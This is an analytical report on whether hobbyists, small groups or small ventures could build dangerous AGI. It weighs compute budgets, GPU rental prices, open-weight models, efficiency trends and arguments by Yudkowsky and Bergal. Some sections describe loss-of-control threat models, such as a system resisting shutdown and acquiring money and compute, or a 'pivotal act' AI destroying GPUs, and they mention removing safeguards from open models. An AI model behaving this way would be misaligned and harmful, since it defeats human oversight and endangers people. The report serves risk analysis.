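# Whether individuals and small teams could build dangerous AGI from cheap compute and open models

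## What small builders would have to do, and why it matters

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as a skilled human. Much of the writing on its dangers concerns the few large companies most likely to build it first. Another argument starts from falling costs. As computers get cheaper and methods improve, work that once took a large company comes within reach of a university group, and some years later of one person at home. If AGI follows the same pattern, the number of people able to build it will grow until it includes someone careless or malicious, and the care the large companies took will no longer protect anyone.

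The risk of catastrophe depends heavily on how many groups can build AGI. Suppose that *n* groups can, and that each has an independent chance *p* of building one that does catastrophic harm. The chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 1%, five builders give a risk of about 5%, and five hundred give more than 99%. Independence is doubtful, since builders who all start from the same downloaded model share its strengths and flaws, but more builders still means more risk. *n* includes only the groups that could build AGI, which so far are far fewer than those that would like to.

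### Origins of the claim

The best-known version of this argument is a joke by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. His paper *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (2008) proposes a "Moore's Law of Mad Science", under which the IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every 18 months. The name refers to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at a regular pace. The serious point is that more computing power lets people build AI with less theoretical understanding, because brute force can replace insight, but it doesn't help them make the AI safe.

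Yudkowsky offered no data for his rate of one IQ point every eighteen months, but even a decline that slow would greatly increase the number of people who meet the threshold if it starts high. If the threshold had been an IQ of 160 in 2006, a number picked purely for illustration, about one person in 32,000 would have met it. Twenty years later it would be thirteen points lower, and about one in 1,100 would meet it, some thirty times as many people.

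In the same chapter, Yudkowsky sorted plans for dealing with AI by how many people have to cooperate. If a single reckless builder can do only limited damage, most builders have to behave. If a single builder can cause a global catastrophe and nobody can prevent the next attempt, everyone has to behave indefinitely, which he compared to dealing cards from a deck until the ace of clubs comes up. He thought that situation unlikely and expected instead that the first system past some threshold of intelligence would settle the outcome by itself. Even then, having many builders matters, because somebody has to finish a safe system before anybody else finishes a sloppy one.

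Asya Bergal (2020), in *AGI in a vulnerable world*, spelled out what would have to be true. The title of her short post for the research group AI Impacts echoes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's phrase for a civilization that some easily available technology could wreck. She described a class of scenarios in which a very large number of people can build unsafe AGI before anyone can build a safe one, and she named four conditions that would make it likely:

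- Safe AGI is considerably harder to build than unsafe AGI.
- Software limits progress in AI more than computing power does.
- The computing power available to individuals grows quickly, and unsafe AGI is a more direct extension of existing techniques than safe AGI.
- Organizations are bad at keeping software secret for long, whether through poor security or because someone extorts the secrets out of researchers.

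She added a related case, in which safe AGI comes first but gives its owners too little defensive advantage against the unsafe systems that follow. She reasoned from what she saw in machine learning at the time, where large organizations made most of the progress and smaller teams followed close behind, reproducing impressive results with far fewer resources. She was not certain that the scenario deserved separate attention, and asked her readers whether it did.

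Of her conditions, secrecy has since mattered less than she supposed, and computing power has mattered more. Many developers publish their models, and in November 2025 the second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put the published models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. But developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. A small team can therefore get a model close to last year's best for free, but can't afford to develop a current leading model itself.

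In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky concludes from the claim that the first groups with AGI must use it for a "pivotal act", a single large action that prevents everyone else from building a dangerous one. He argues that an agreement among the powerful actors to hold back would only delay the problem, because weaker actors with an ever smaller share of the world's computing power will become able to build AGI later. Nor would it be enough for a group to make its own AI harmless, since another project could still destroy the world six months later. His example of a pivotal act is an AI that burns all the world's GPUs, the specialized chips on which developers train AI. He says that he does not advocate this and means it only to show how powerful such a system would have to be. A system that powerful would also be very dangerous if its builders had failed to align it, that is, to make it do what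 they intend.

In the essay's timetable, five other actors gain the ability to destroy the world two years after the leader does, though Yudkowsky does not derive either number. The rival he names repeatedly is Facebook's AI research division, a large corporate lab. He mentions an "eager open-source collaborative" once, as the next threat if somebody manages to stop Facebook. A few large competitors are therefore enough to support the case for urgency, but the argument that restraint can never be more than a delay depends on small builders.

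That second case also matters for ordinary policy. If only organized labs (companies or institutes with hundreds of specialists and their own large computing clusters) can build AGI, then a law or agreement that binds perhaps a dozen organizations covers everyone who could build it. If a few friends on a personal budget can do it, governments would have to watch chip sales, downloads and private computers worldwide, or rely on some defence that works after AGI has been built.

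### Misuse and loss of control

People who worry about small groups having AI often mean one of two quite different dangers, and evidence for one is regularly used in arguments about the other.

One is misuse, in which a person uses a model that somebody else built for a specific harm, such as breaking into a computer network or working on a biological weapon. The person wants the harm and directs the effort. The model only has to be good at the part of the job that the person finds hard, so it doesn't need general intelligence. Misuse is already happening. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes criminal groups and state-associated attackers actively using general-purpose AI. It also describes a competition in which an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that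 the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons.

The other danger is that somebody creates a general, autonomous system and cannot control it. The same assessment classes this as a malfunction, not malicious use, and defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control." The builder may intend no harm. The system has to be capable across a wide range of work, because it must keep running when people try to shut it down, finding money, computers and ways around obstacles without human help. Based on evidence up to December 2025, the experts judged that current systems lacked the necessary capabilities but were improving in relevant areas.

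Stripping the safeguards from a published model, so that it no longer refuses harmful requests, immediately increases the risk of misuse, because the model may now explain things it used to withhold. It matters much less for loss of control, because removing refusals doesn't make the model more capable. Conversely, a system that could support itself and resist shutdown would be a worry even if it were useless to a terrorist. The two risks overlap somewhat, since a malicious person might release an uncontrolled system on purpose. But that person still has to build or obtain a system able to escape control, and so faces the same practical obstacles as a careless person. Yudkowsky's and Bergal's claim concerns systems that could escape control.

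### What a builder works with

Today's general-purpose AI models are neural networks, which pass data through many layers of simple arithmetic units joined by connections of adjustable strength. Each strength is a number, called a parameter or weight, and a large model has many billions of them. Training sets these numbers automatically. The model makes a prediction, the software measures the error, called the loss, and an algorithm shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. In a healthy training run, the loss falls for weeks. A sudden jump is called a loss spike. If the loss rises and never recovers, engineers call it a divergence, and some of the money spent on the run has probably been wasted.

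The first stage of training, and usually the most expensive, is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict enormous amounts of data, mostly text from the internet. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Fine-tuning trains the existing model further on a much smaller set of examples or tasks, for instance to make it answer questions politely or read X-ray images. Inference means running the finished model to get output. Each answer costs little, but the total cost grows with use.

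Computing work is measured in FLOP, or arithmetic operations, and hardware speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). The largest training runs probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, according to an assessment reported in *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a post on the legal blog Inside Privacy. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for one another, so a training run achieves only part of their theoretical speed, a share called utilization. At 40% utilization, a data-centre chip with a theoretical speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. One such chip would need 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds, or about 8,000 years, to complete 10²⁶ FLOP, and a hundred thousand would need about a month.

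The result is a file of parameters, and anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model. Many developers of frontier models, the most capable models at a given date, keep the file private and sell access. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the file. Anyone can modify such a model, its safeguards are easier to remove, and the developer can never recall it. The open-model lag is the time between a frontier model reaching a given capability level and an open-weight model matching it.

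A model on its own only turns input into output. To make it act, programmers combine it with a scaffold, and the two together are called an agent. The scaffold is ordinary software that gives the model a memory, tools such as a web browser, and a loop that carries out each step the model outputs and returns the result as input for the next one.

### Three budgets and four routes

"Small builder" covers people with very different budgets. A hobbyist has less than about $10,000 to spend. A small group, such as a few researchers with a grant, has up to about $1 million. A small venture has up to about $100 million and a few dozen staff, which is small only compared with the organized labs.

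The easiest approach for a small builder is to download an open-weight model and put it in an agent loop. This takes ordinary programming and enough hardware for inference. Very few people will lack the skill, and computing power is an obstacle mainly if the model is very large or the builder wants to run thousands of copies. But the available models may not be capable enough. If none comes close to general intelligence, the builder has to hope that a clever loop makes up the difference. If a developer does publish one that comes close, the builder's own contribution hardly matters, and when hobbyists get AGI depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones and whether developers keep publishing their models.

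A builder can also fine-tune the downloaded model first. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a reported computing cost of about $10,000 for fine-tuning DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese open-weight model, excluding pretraining. One cheap method is distillation, in which a weaker "student" model trains on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Some researchers have got strong results from as few as 1,000 examples. Fine-tuning a model takes more skill than using it as downloaded, because the builder has to choose the data and notice when training has damaged the model. Distillation also needs an existing teacher, so it spreads capabilities but cannot by itself push past the best existing model, however much the builder spends. It is less clear whether other kinds of fine-tuning can do so on a small budget.

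A builder who trains a model from scratch does not depend on which models others publish, but computing power becomes the obvious obstacle. If a leading system costs $300 million, at the low end of "hundreds of millions", that is three times the budget of the largest small venture and 30,000 times that of a hobbyist. The builder also needs skill. Published papers describe how to train a large model, but keeping a training run from diverging may depend partly on tacit knowledge, which people gain by practice and written instructions do not fully convey.

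The price of reaching a *given* level of capability does fall, however. Each year, it takes less computation to reach a level that someone has already reached, a trend researchers call catch-up algorithmic progress. Pilz, Heim and Brown, in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), separate two effects of these efficiency gains. The "access effect" is that training to a fixed level takes less investment over time, so more actors can afford it. The "performance effect" is that a fixed investment buys a better model. In their illustration with three actors, the large investor reaches a certain capability first and is well beyond it by the time an actor with a moderate budget gets there. On this model, a small builder who pays for training the usual way can eventually reach the same capability, but won't be the first to do so.

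The remaining route for a small builder is to discover an algorithm that needs so much less compute than present methods that a small budget suffices. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that such an algorithm exists. The obstacle is a missing idea, and such ideas can be very simple. In a passage about safety in *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky recalls that for the field's first decades most neural networks used a fragile mathematical function called the sigmoid. Researchers later replaced it with a function that works far better and consists only of "take the number, or zero if it is negative". Anyone could have typed that line on a home computer, but it took decades to catch on. A builder with the right idea might need neither a cluster nor a published model, and we could learn little from falling hardware prices about how soon someone will have that idea.

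## How much computing power individuals and small groups can afford

Builders without a revolutionary idea have to pay for computation, and a short formula shows roughly how much a given sum buys:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilization × seconds

The usual unit for pricing AI computing is the H100, a data-centre chip that Nvidia released in 2022. Its peak speed is about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, so at 40% utilization it performs 1.44 × 10¹⁸ FLOP an hour. In late November 2026 an H100 rented for $2.95 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). At that price a dollar bought about 4.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, and at $2.50 an hour it would buy 5.8 × 10¹⁷.

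### What each budget buys

The table ranks three budgets and four well-known models by the amount of computation.

| Budget or model | Computation (FLOP) | Cost at $2.95 per H100-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Budget of $1,000 | 4.9 × 10²⁰ | $1,000 |
| GPT-2 (2019) | about 2 × 10²¹ | $4,100 |
| Budget of $100,000 | 4.9 × 10²² | $100,000 |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3.1 × 10²³ | $640,000 |
| Budget of $10 million | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | $10 million |
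| GPT-4 (2023) | about 2 × 10²⁵ | $41 million |
| Grok 4 (2025) | about 5 × 10²⁶ | $1 billion |

The GPT-3 figure is the most solid, because OpenAI published the model's size and the amount of text it trained on. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a short piece of text). GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or 3.1 × 10²³, operations. OpenAI never released these numbers for GPT-4, so outsiders have to estimate. The research institute Epoch AI puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, at 1 to 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and describes GPT-4 as similar. It labels some of its other estimates "speculative". The Grok 4 figure also comes from Epoch AI, which in mid-2026 listed the model's training run as the largest known. There may well be larger ones, since the leading developers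 now say little about their runs.

A hobbyist who spends the full $10,000 can buy more computation than it took to train GPT-2. A small group with $1 million can buy one and a half times the computation used for GPT-3. The largest of the small ventures, with $100 million, can buy more than twice GPT-4's computation but only a tenth of Grok 4's. These figures assume 40% utilization and a budget spent entirely on a single training run that works the first time. At 20% utilization, a team gets half as much computation.

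Nobody knows how much computing power AGI would need, and estimates based on the human brain vary too widely to settle the question. The table shows how far individuals and small groups are behind the leading developers, and that gap has been growing. Epoch AI finds that the training computation of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth continues and prices stay constant, a budget that covers a tenth of a frontier training run this year will cover a fiftieth of one next year.

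### Prices from 2024 to late 2026

Renting chips got cheaper through 2024 and most of 2025. The consultancy IntuitionLabs found that by late 2025 an H100 cost far less to rent than when it reached the cloud market in 2023. Amazon's cloud service had cut its price by about 44% in June 2025, and small providers charged between $1.49 and $2.99 an hour. Most people in the business expected prices to keep falling as newer chips arrived.

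The price of a one-year H100 rental contract rose from a low of $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026, according to the index published with SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. *The Great GPU Shortage* attributes the rise mainly to demand for inference, especially from agents that work through long tasks and from companies running open-weight models. Small builders want chips for the same purposes, so they have to compete with these buyers.

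Rents kept rising through the year for nearly every type of chip. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports figures from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz showing that, from January to autumn 2026, rents rose 35% for the H100, 120% for the newer B200 and 160% for the H200, an H100 with more memory. Even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent than in January.

Small customers often pay well above the index price. In mid-October, completed H100 rentals averaged $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The average gives more weight to high-volume rentals, so someone who wants eight chips for a weekend will probably pay closer to the advertised price. The cloud company Nebius raised its on-demand price from $3.85 to $4.50 on 1 October, as Asianet Newsable's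 *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* reported. Amazon charged $5.97 for capacity that customers reserve and pay for in advance, according to the October 2026 update of IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025). At Nebius's new price, a dollar buys 3.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, a third less than in the table.

An H100 is too expensive for a hobbyist to buy. A single card cost $25,000 to $35,000 in July 2026, not including the server, according to *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026), a guide from the rental company Spheron. At $30,000, a card costs as much as renting one continuously for 14 months.

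Gaming cards are a cheaper alternative. Nvidia's RTX 5090 went on sale in January 2025 at $1,999 and has about a fifth of an H100's speed for this kind of work. Running day and night for a year at 40% utilization, it does about 2.6 × 10²¹ operations, slightly more than it took to train GPT-2. Renting hardware for the same computation would cost over $5,000, so buying the card saves money for a hobbyist who can wait a year. However, the card would need more than a century to do the computation used to train GPT-3. It also has only 32 gigabytes of memory, compared with the H100's 80, which limits the size of the model it can hold.

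Some desktop machines are slower but have much more memory. Nvidia's DGX Spark, which launched in October 2025 at $3,999, has 128 gigabytes. Apple's Mac Studio with 512 gigabytes cost about $9,500 at its launch in March 2025, just within the hobbyist's budget. The open-weight model DeepSeek-V3, which cost millions of dollars to train, has 671 billion parameters. If software compresses each parameter to four bits, they take up about 336 gigabytes, so a hobbyist can run the model at home on that Mac Studio.

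Owners can also link several of these computers so that each holds part of a larger model. This works acceptably for inference, because only a little data passes between the machines for each token. Training requires them to exchange far more. The fastest ordinary cable between two Mac Studios carries about 10 gigabytes a second, while each chip in Nvidia's current data-centre racks exchanges data at 1,800 gigabytes a second.

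The memory shortage has hurt this end of the market in particular. In early 2026, SemiAnalysis expected contract prices for LPDDR5, the family of memory these desktop machines use, to reach about four times their level of a year before, and prices for ordinary server memory to reach five times theirs. Server makers then raised their own prices by more than the extra cost of the parts. Launch prices are therefore probably a poor guide to what these desktop machines cost by late 2026. Renting doesn't avoid the increases, because the rent for Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card, rose about 65% over the year, according to Asianet Newsable.

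### The cost of reproducing GPT-2

Although chips have become more expensive, reproducing an old model is now very cheap. In 2019, GPT-2 could write a passable paragraph but was good at little else. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, says that training it took 32 of Google's TPU v3 processors 168 hours at $8 an hour each, or about $43,000 in total (quoted in Willison, 2026).

In October 2025 Karpathy released *nanochat*, a short, readable program that trains a chatbot from scratch on one machine with eight H100 GPUs, which cost around $24 an hour to rent. Willison reported at the launch that four hours of training produced a model that could hold a conversation, and that twelve hours produced one slightly better than GPT-2. Karpathy then started a leaderboard for the fastest training runs to match GPT-2's score on CORE, which combines results from 22 tests.

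| Date | Training time | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 (original) | 168 hours | $43,000 |
| October 2025 | 12 hours | $290 |
| 29 January 2026 | 3.04 hours | $73 |
| 5 February 2026 | 2.76 hours | $66 |
| 4 March 2026 | 2.02 hours | $48 |
| 14 March 2026 | 1.65 hours | $40 |

The last entry comes from RepoPilot, a site that automatically summarizes software projects. The record before it was 1.80 hours. *Auto-research*, by the blogger adlrocha, describes how an AI agent that Karpathy had set to run training experiments by itself achieved that time.

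Karpathy calculated that the January result cost 600 times less than the original GPT-2, which means the cost fell by a factor of about 2.5 each year for seven years. Most of the saving came from using less computation. He estimates that training the model took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about one-fiftieth of the usual estimate for GPT-2. The price of each operation also fell by a factor of about twelve.

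Work by large companies accounts for part of the speedup. The biggest improvement on the 2026 leaderboard, from 2.76 hours to 2.02, came when the contributors switched to ClimbMix, a collection of training text that Nvidia had prepared and given away. The entry that introduced 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles an H100's theoretical speed, cut the time only from 3.04 hours to 2.91. That entry also changed the size of the model, so it doesn't isolate the effect of 8-bit arithmetic, but it suggests that little of a chip's extra peak speed may turn into faster training.

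A $40 model is also only as good as GPT-2. Karpathy says talking to it is like talking to a kindergartener. The project is better evidence that individuals can learn the whole process and practise it cheaply. He tests changes by training a 12-layer model for about five minutes. Each run costs $2, so individuals can afford for most of their experiments to fail.

### What DeepSeek-V3's training cost leaves out

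Experiments are a major expense in developing large models, but published training costs usually omit them. DeepSeek-V3 is the best-known example. Its final training run took 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 made for the Chinese market. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour and calculated a cost of $5.6 million. Many people took this to be the cost of creating a leading model, although it excluded earlier experiments. At $2.95 per GPU-hour, the same run would cost $8.2 million.

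DeepSeek-V3's final training run was efficient. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) compares it with the final run of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took about 30.84 million H100 hours, eleven times as many. DeepSeek-V3 uses about 37 billion of its parameters for each token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At six operations per active parameter per token, the budget formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Over 2.788 million chip-hours, that is 3.3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second per chip, a plausible utilization of 33%. The claim about the final run is therefore believable, and a small venture could pay for a similar one.

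But DeepSeek said that the figure excluded its earlier research and its experiments with designs, algorithms and data. It also leaves out salaries, the work of collecting and cleaning trillions of tokens, and the cost of renting chips that sit idle while engineers diagnose problems. A run that fails halfway and has to start again costs 50% more, and DeepSeek reported that its run had no such failure.

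OpenAI's spending gives a clearer idea of how much the missing items add. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and projected about $9 billion for 2025. That is many times the cost of any single run in the table apart from Grok 4's. Epoch AI also argues that GPT-5's final run used less computation than the final run of its predecessor, GPT-4.5, but that GPT-5 probably took more computation to develop once experiments are included. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas says companies spend so much beforehand to be sure they have the right algorithm before committing to a long and costly run.

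Doing that research on tiny models, as Karpathy does, would help small builders, but Josephson and his colleagues at the University of Chicago doubt that it can produce the most valuable discoveries. They tested several well-known improvements on a model with 165 million parameters. Three of them, which help at any scale, together cut the computation needed to reach a given loss by a factor of about 3.5. By the researchers' reading of earlier work, the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, cuts computation by a factor of 10 to 50 on large models and by much less on small ones. They conclude that the biggest past advances needed large amounts of computation to develop and confirm. Their own experiments were small and covered only pretraining, so this conclusion rests mostly on the historical record. DeepSeek fits the pattern, since the techniques that saved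 it the most also work best at scale.

A small builder can skip much of the research by copying a published recipe. Even so, a venture that repeated DeepSeek's run, spent as much on trial runs as on the final one, and paid thirty people $300,000 each for a year would need about $25 million, three times the cost of the run alone. A small venture could still afford that, but it is far more than a small group could spend.

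### Why money alone does not buy a cluster

A thousand chips in a thousand places are less useful for training a large model than a thousand in one building, even if they run for the same number of hours. The chips share the work and have to combine their results after every step before any of them can continue, so one slow connection delays them all. Many recent models, including DeepSeek-V3, are even harder to train this way because they consist of many specialized sub-networks on different chips. At every layer, the software has to send each token to the right sub-networks and collect the results.

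NVIDIA, which sells the equipment and benefits from making this point, says that beyond a certain number of chips, moving data between them takes longer than the arithmetic, and adding more no longer speeds up training. Its current racks connect 72 chips at 1.8 terabytes a second each. Between racks, each chip gets 100 gigabytes a second, about an eighteenth as much. The builder has to rent chips that are already connected this way, and few providers have large groups to spare.

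According to SemiAnalysis, most large providers prefer to rent out chips for at least a year, and ideally for two or three. The biggest deals run for four or five years and cover tens of thousands of chips, and the customers are mostly AI labs.

A minimum rental term can roughly quadruple the cost. To match GPT-4's training computation in three months, a venture needs about 6,300 H100s. Renting them for only those three months at the March 2026 contract price of $2.35 per chip per hour would cost $33 million. If the provider requires a full year, the cost rises to $130 million, more than the largest small venture has. The venture could sublet the chips for the other nine months, as SemiAnalysis has heard of customers doing, but it would then be running a second business and could lose money if rental prices fell.

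In early 2026 many customers could not get chips at any reasonable price. When SemiAnalysis looked for just 64 H100s or H200s, half the providers it asked had sold out. Customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September. A small group that did get 64 H100s and ran them for a year could perform about 8 × 10²³ FLOP, enough to train GPT-3 two or three times, but would need 25 years to match the compute used to train GPT-4.

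Conditions had not eased much by December. Mint's *Indian AI startups face margin squeeze* quotes an executive at the Mumbai cloud company Neysa, who says customers renewing one-year H100 contracts face price increases of 50 to 70%. About two years earlier, most of Neysa's clients wanted contracts of six to twelve months, but some are now signing for at least three years to protect themselves against shortages and further price rises.

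Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. A well-connected venture may therefore find a chip owner willing to make a deal, and a glut would quickly make such deals easier. But the largest clusters are far larger than anything a small builder could rent. Lee (2025) calculated that the biggest site at the time could complete more than twenty GPT-4-scale training runs every month (*Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*). Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1* reported that by November 2026 Colossus 2, the data centre of Elon Musk's AI company, had about 550,000 chips of a newer and faster generation than the H100.

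Volunteers can also pool their chips over the internet. Each participant trains a copy of the model separately for many steps and only occasionally exchanges a compressed summary of the changes, which reduces the traffic enough for ordinary connections. The largest well-documented run of this kind produced Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters and 70 contributors, which its organizers announced in March 2026. A rival company, 0G Labs (2026), responded with a press release claiming that it had trained a model with 107 billion parameters eight months earlier over links of one gigabit a second, and that it was now training the model again in public. Covenant-72B trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, which took roughly 5 × 10²³ FLOP. This is one and a half times the computation used for GPT-3 and a thousandth of that used for Grok 4. A small group could rent that much computing power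 for about $1 million.

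## How fast frontier capability reaches small budgets

Chip prices determine what a small builder can train today, but efficiency matters more over several years. In 2017 it cost over $1,000 to train a program that classified the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93% accuracy. By 2021 it cost $5, according to Pilz, Heim and Brown's *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. The cost fell by a factor of about 3.8 each year.

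The researchers split this gain into two steps. Hardware turns dollars into operations, and algorithms turn operations into performance. An improvement in either step helps bring last year's model within a small group's reach (the access effect) and also makes the leader's next model better (the performance effect).

Leaders can extend their advantage by raising their spending faster than everyone else and by keeping their best methods private. Their advantage shrinks on tasks where performance has a ceiling. For example, programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and a bigger budget can't improve much on that. Leaders also give up some of their advantage when they publish a model's parameters, because everyone else can then use the model without paying to train it.

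### Why the gap in loss eventually narrows

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that large investors will lose most of their advantage even without a ceiling on any particular task. A "meek" model is one trained or run on a small budget. Their argument starts from an equation that researchers have fitted to many training runs:

L = E + A·C^(−a)

L is the loss and C is the computation used in training. E is the lowest loss any model can reach, because human text is partly unpredictable. The paper uses E = 1.7, A = 1,070 and a = 0.155. Because the exponent a is so small, halving the gap between L and E takes nearly 90 times as much computation.

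Suppose two builders each start with $1,000, which in the paper buys 10²⁰ FLOP. Each year, better hardware multiplies the computation per dollar by 1.4, and better algorithms make each operation 2.8 times as effective. If one builder keeps spending $1,000, its effective computation grows 3.9-fold every year. The other builder, the leader, also multiplies its spending by about 3.6 every year, so its effective computation grows 14-fold. Putting these rates into the equation gives the following losses.

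| Year | Leader's spending | Loss above the floor, fixed $1,000 | Loss above the floor, leader | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 1 | $3,600 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.12 |
| 3 | $45,000 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 15 | $195 billion | 0.04 | 0.002 | 0.03 |

The leader's loss falls faster at first, so the gap widens. Later the leader is so close to the floor that even a very large increase in spending barely lowers its loss, while the small builder still has room to improve. The gap peaks after ln(ln 14 / ln 3.9) / (a × ln 3.6) years, where a is the exponent. That is about 3.3 years after the small budget was last enough to train a leading model. GPT-2's budget was enough in 2019, so the gap for a builder who still spends that much would have peaked around 2022. An older estimate of the exponent, 0.057, puts the peak at about ten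 years.

However, the small builder's lag, measured in years, keeps growing. In year ten the $1,000 model has roughly the leader's loss from year five, and in year twenty it has the leader's loss from year ten. The leader therefore reaches every level first, as Pilz, Heim and Brown expect. The two papers leave open how much a small difference in loss matters once both models are near the floor.

### Whether a small gap in loss means a small gap in capability

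Gundlach and colleagues calculate how much text an ideal observer would need to tell which of two models predicts it better, with a 5% chance of error. The observer needs about 2.65 tokens divided by the gap in loss, so the amount rises as the gap narrows. They take this rise as support for convergence, but with the gaps in the table, the observer needs only 30 tokens in year ten and about 80 in year fifteen, the length of a short paragraph. A person would need more text, but the models are still distinguishable.

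They also convert loss into scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects, by fitting an S-shaped curve to the results of existing models. The scores of the two builders' models converge, but this is partly because the curve flattens at 80%, the highest score in their data, so any two models near that level get similar scores.

Small-budget models take longer to catch up with frontier models on long tasks than on exams. If every step has to succeed, the chance of finishing a task is the chance of getting one step right raised to the power of the number of steps. A model that gets 99% of steps right finishes a hundred-step task 37% of the time, and one that gets 98% right finishes it 13% of the time. A dangerous autonomous system would have to complete very long tasks, so performance on long tasks matters more for this report's question than exam scores.

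Average loss also hides gains in rarely used skills. Very little text on the internet depends on arithmetic, so when a model learns to add, its average loss falls only slightly.

The equation describes models that imitate a fixed body of human text. Developers now also train models on text that other models wrote and with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the software strengthens whatever worked. Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether their result holds for these methods, or for contests, where a slight advantage may be enough to win nearly every time. Breaking into a defended computer network is such a contest.

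Their data on real models are mixed. Among models that cost $0.50 to $1 per million tokens to use, the best came much closer to the overall leader on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the exam. When they compared models by number of parameters, a rough stand-in for training cost, the gap looked constant or seemed to grow. The evidence for convergence is therefore stronger for running models than for training them.

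### What GPT-4's level costs three years later

How soon a small builder can train an old frontier model from scratch depends on the speed of catch-up algorithmic progress, and published estimates of that speed differ enormously. The table starts with GPT-4's training compute, roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would cost $41 million at late-2026 compute rental prices. It then applies three years of progress at each of four estimated rates.

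| Yearly fall in computation | Fall after three years | FLOP needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 27 times | 7 × 10²³ | $1.5 million |
| 6 times | 216 times | 9 × 10²² | $190,000 |
| 16 times | 4,096 times | 5 × 10²¹ | $10,000 |
| 60 times | 216,000 times | 9 × 10¹⁹ | $190 |

The lowest rate comes from research by Anson Ho and colleagues on models from 2012 to 2023, and covers only pretraining. Epoch AI gets a factor of six a year by combining its measure of capability with data on training computation and separating the effect of better software from that of bigger runs. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a blog post covering 2023 to 2025, gives the two highest rates and includes improvements made after pretraining. For each level on an index of ten benchmarks, it fits a line through the models that reached that level with less computation than any before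 them. The median of these lines gives a factor of 16 a year, and an average weighted by the author's judgement gives about 60.

GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so the table describes March 2026. The highest estimate is clearly wrong for that date, because it implies that 9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP would be enough to match GPT-4. That is only about twice what Karpathy's *nanochat* needed in early 2026 to match GPT-2, and no known model comes anywhere near GPT-4 with so little compute.

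Actual models fit the lower estimates better. Microsoft's Phi-4, released in December 2024, scores 131 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks. GPT-4 scored 126 at its release. Epoch AI estimates that Phi-4's training took 9.3 × 10²³ FLOP, about a twenty-third of GPT-4's, which implies that the compute needed to match GPT-4 fell sixfold each year. Google's Gemma 3 27B, released three months after Phi-4, also scores 131 but took 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which implies a threefold fall each year. Both models score higher than GPT-4, so a developer could probably have matched GPT-4 with even less compute. But if a developer distils a small model from a larger one, the small model's FLOP count excludes the compute used to train the larger one.

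The blog post's results also vary too much to support a precise rate. For single levels of capability, they range from about 2 to 30,000 times a year. At one level, the trend line depends heavily on EXAONE 4.0, a model with 1.2 billion parameters that the index ranks alongside Llama 3.1 405B, which has over 300 times as many. The two are unlikely to be equally useful, and the small model may simply suit the tests. A critic in the comments suspected that two inefficient large models explained most of the result, but withdrew that objection after the author reran the analysis without them and still got 16 and 44 times a year. The critic thinks the method exaggerates, but still forecast a 13-fold fall on this index over the following year. The author's overall estimate is 20 times a year, with an 80% range from 2 to 200.

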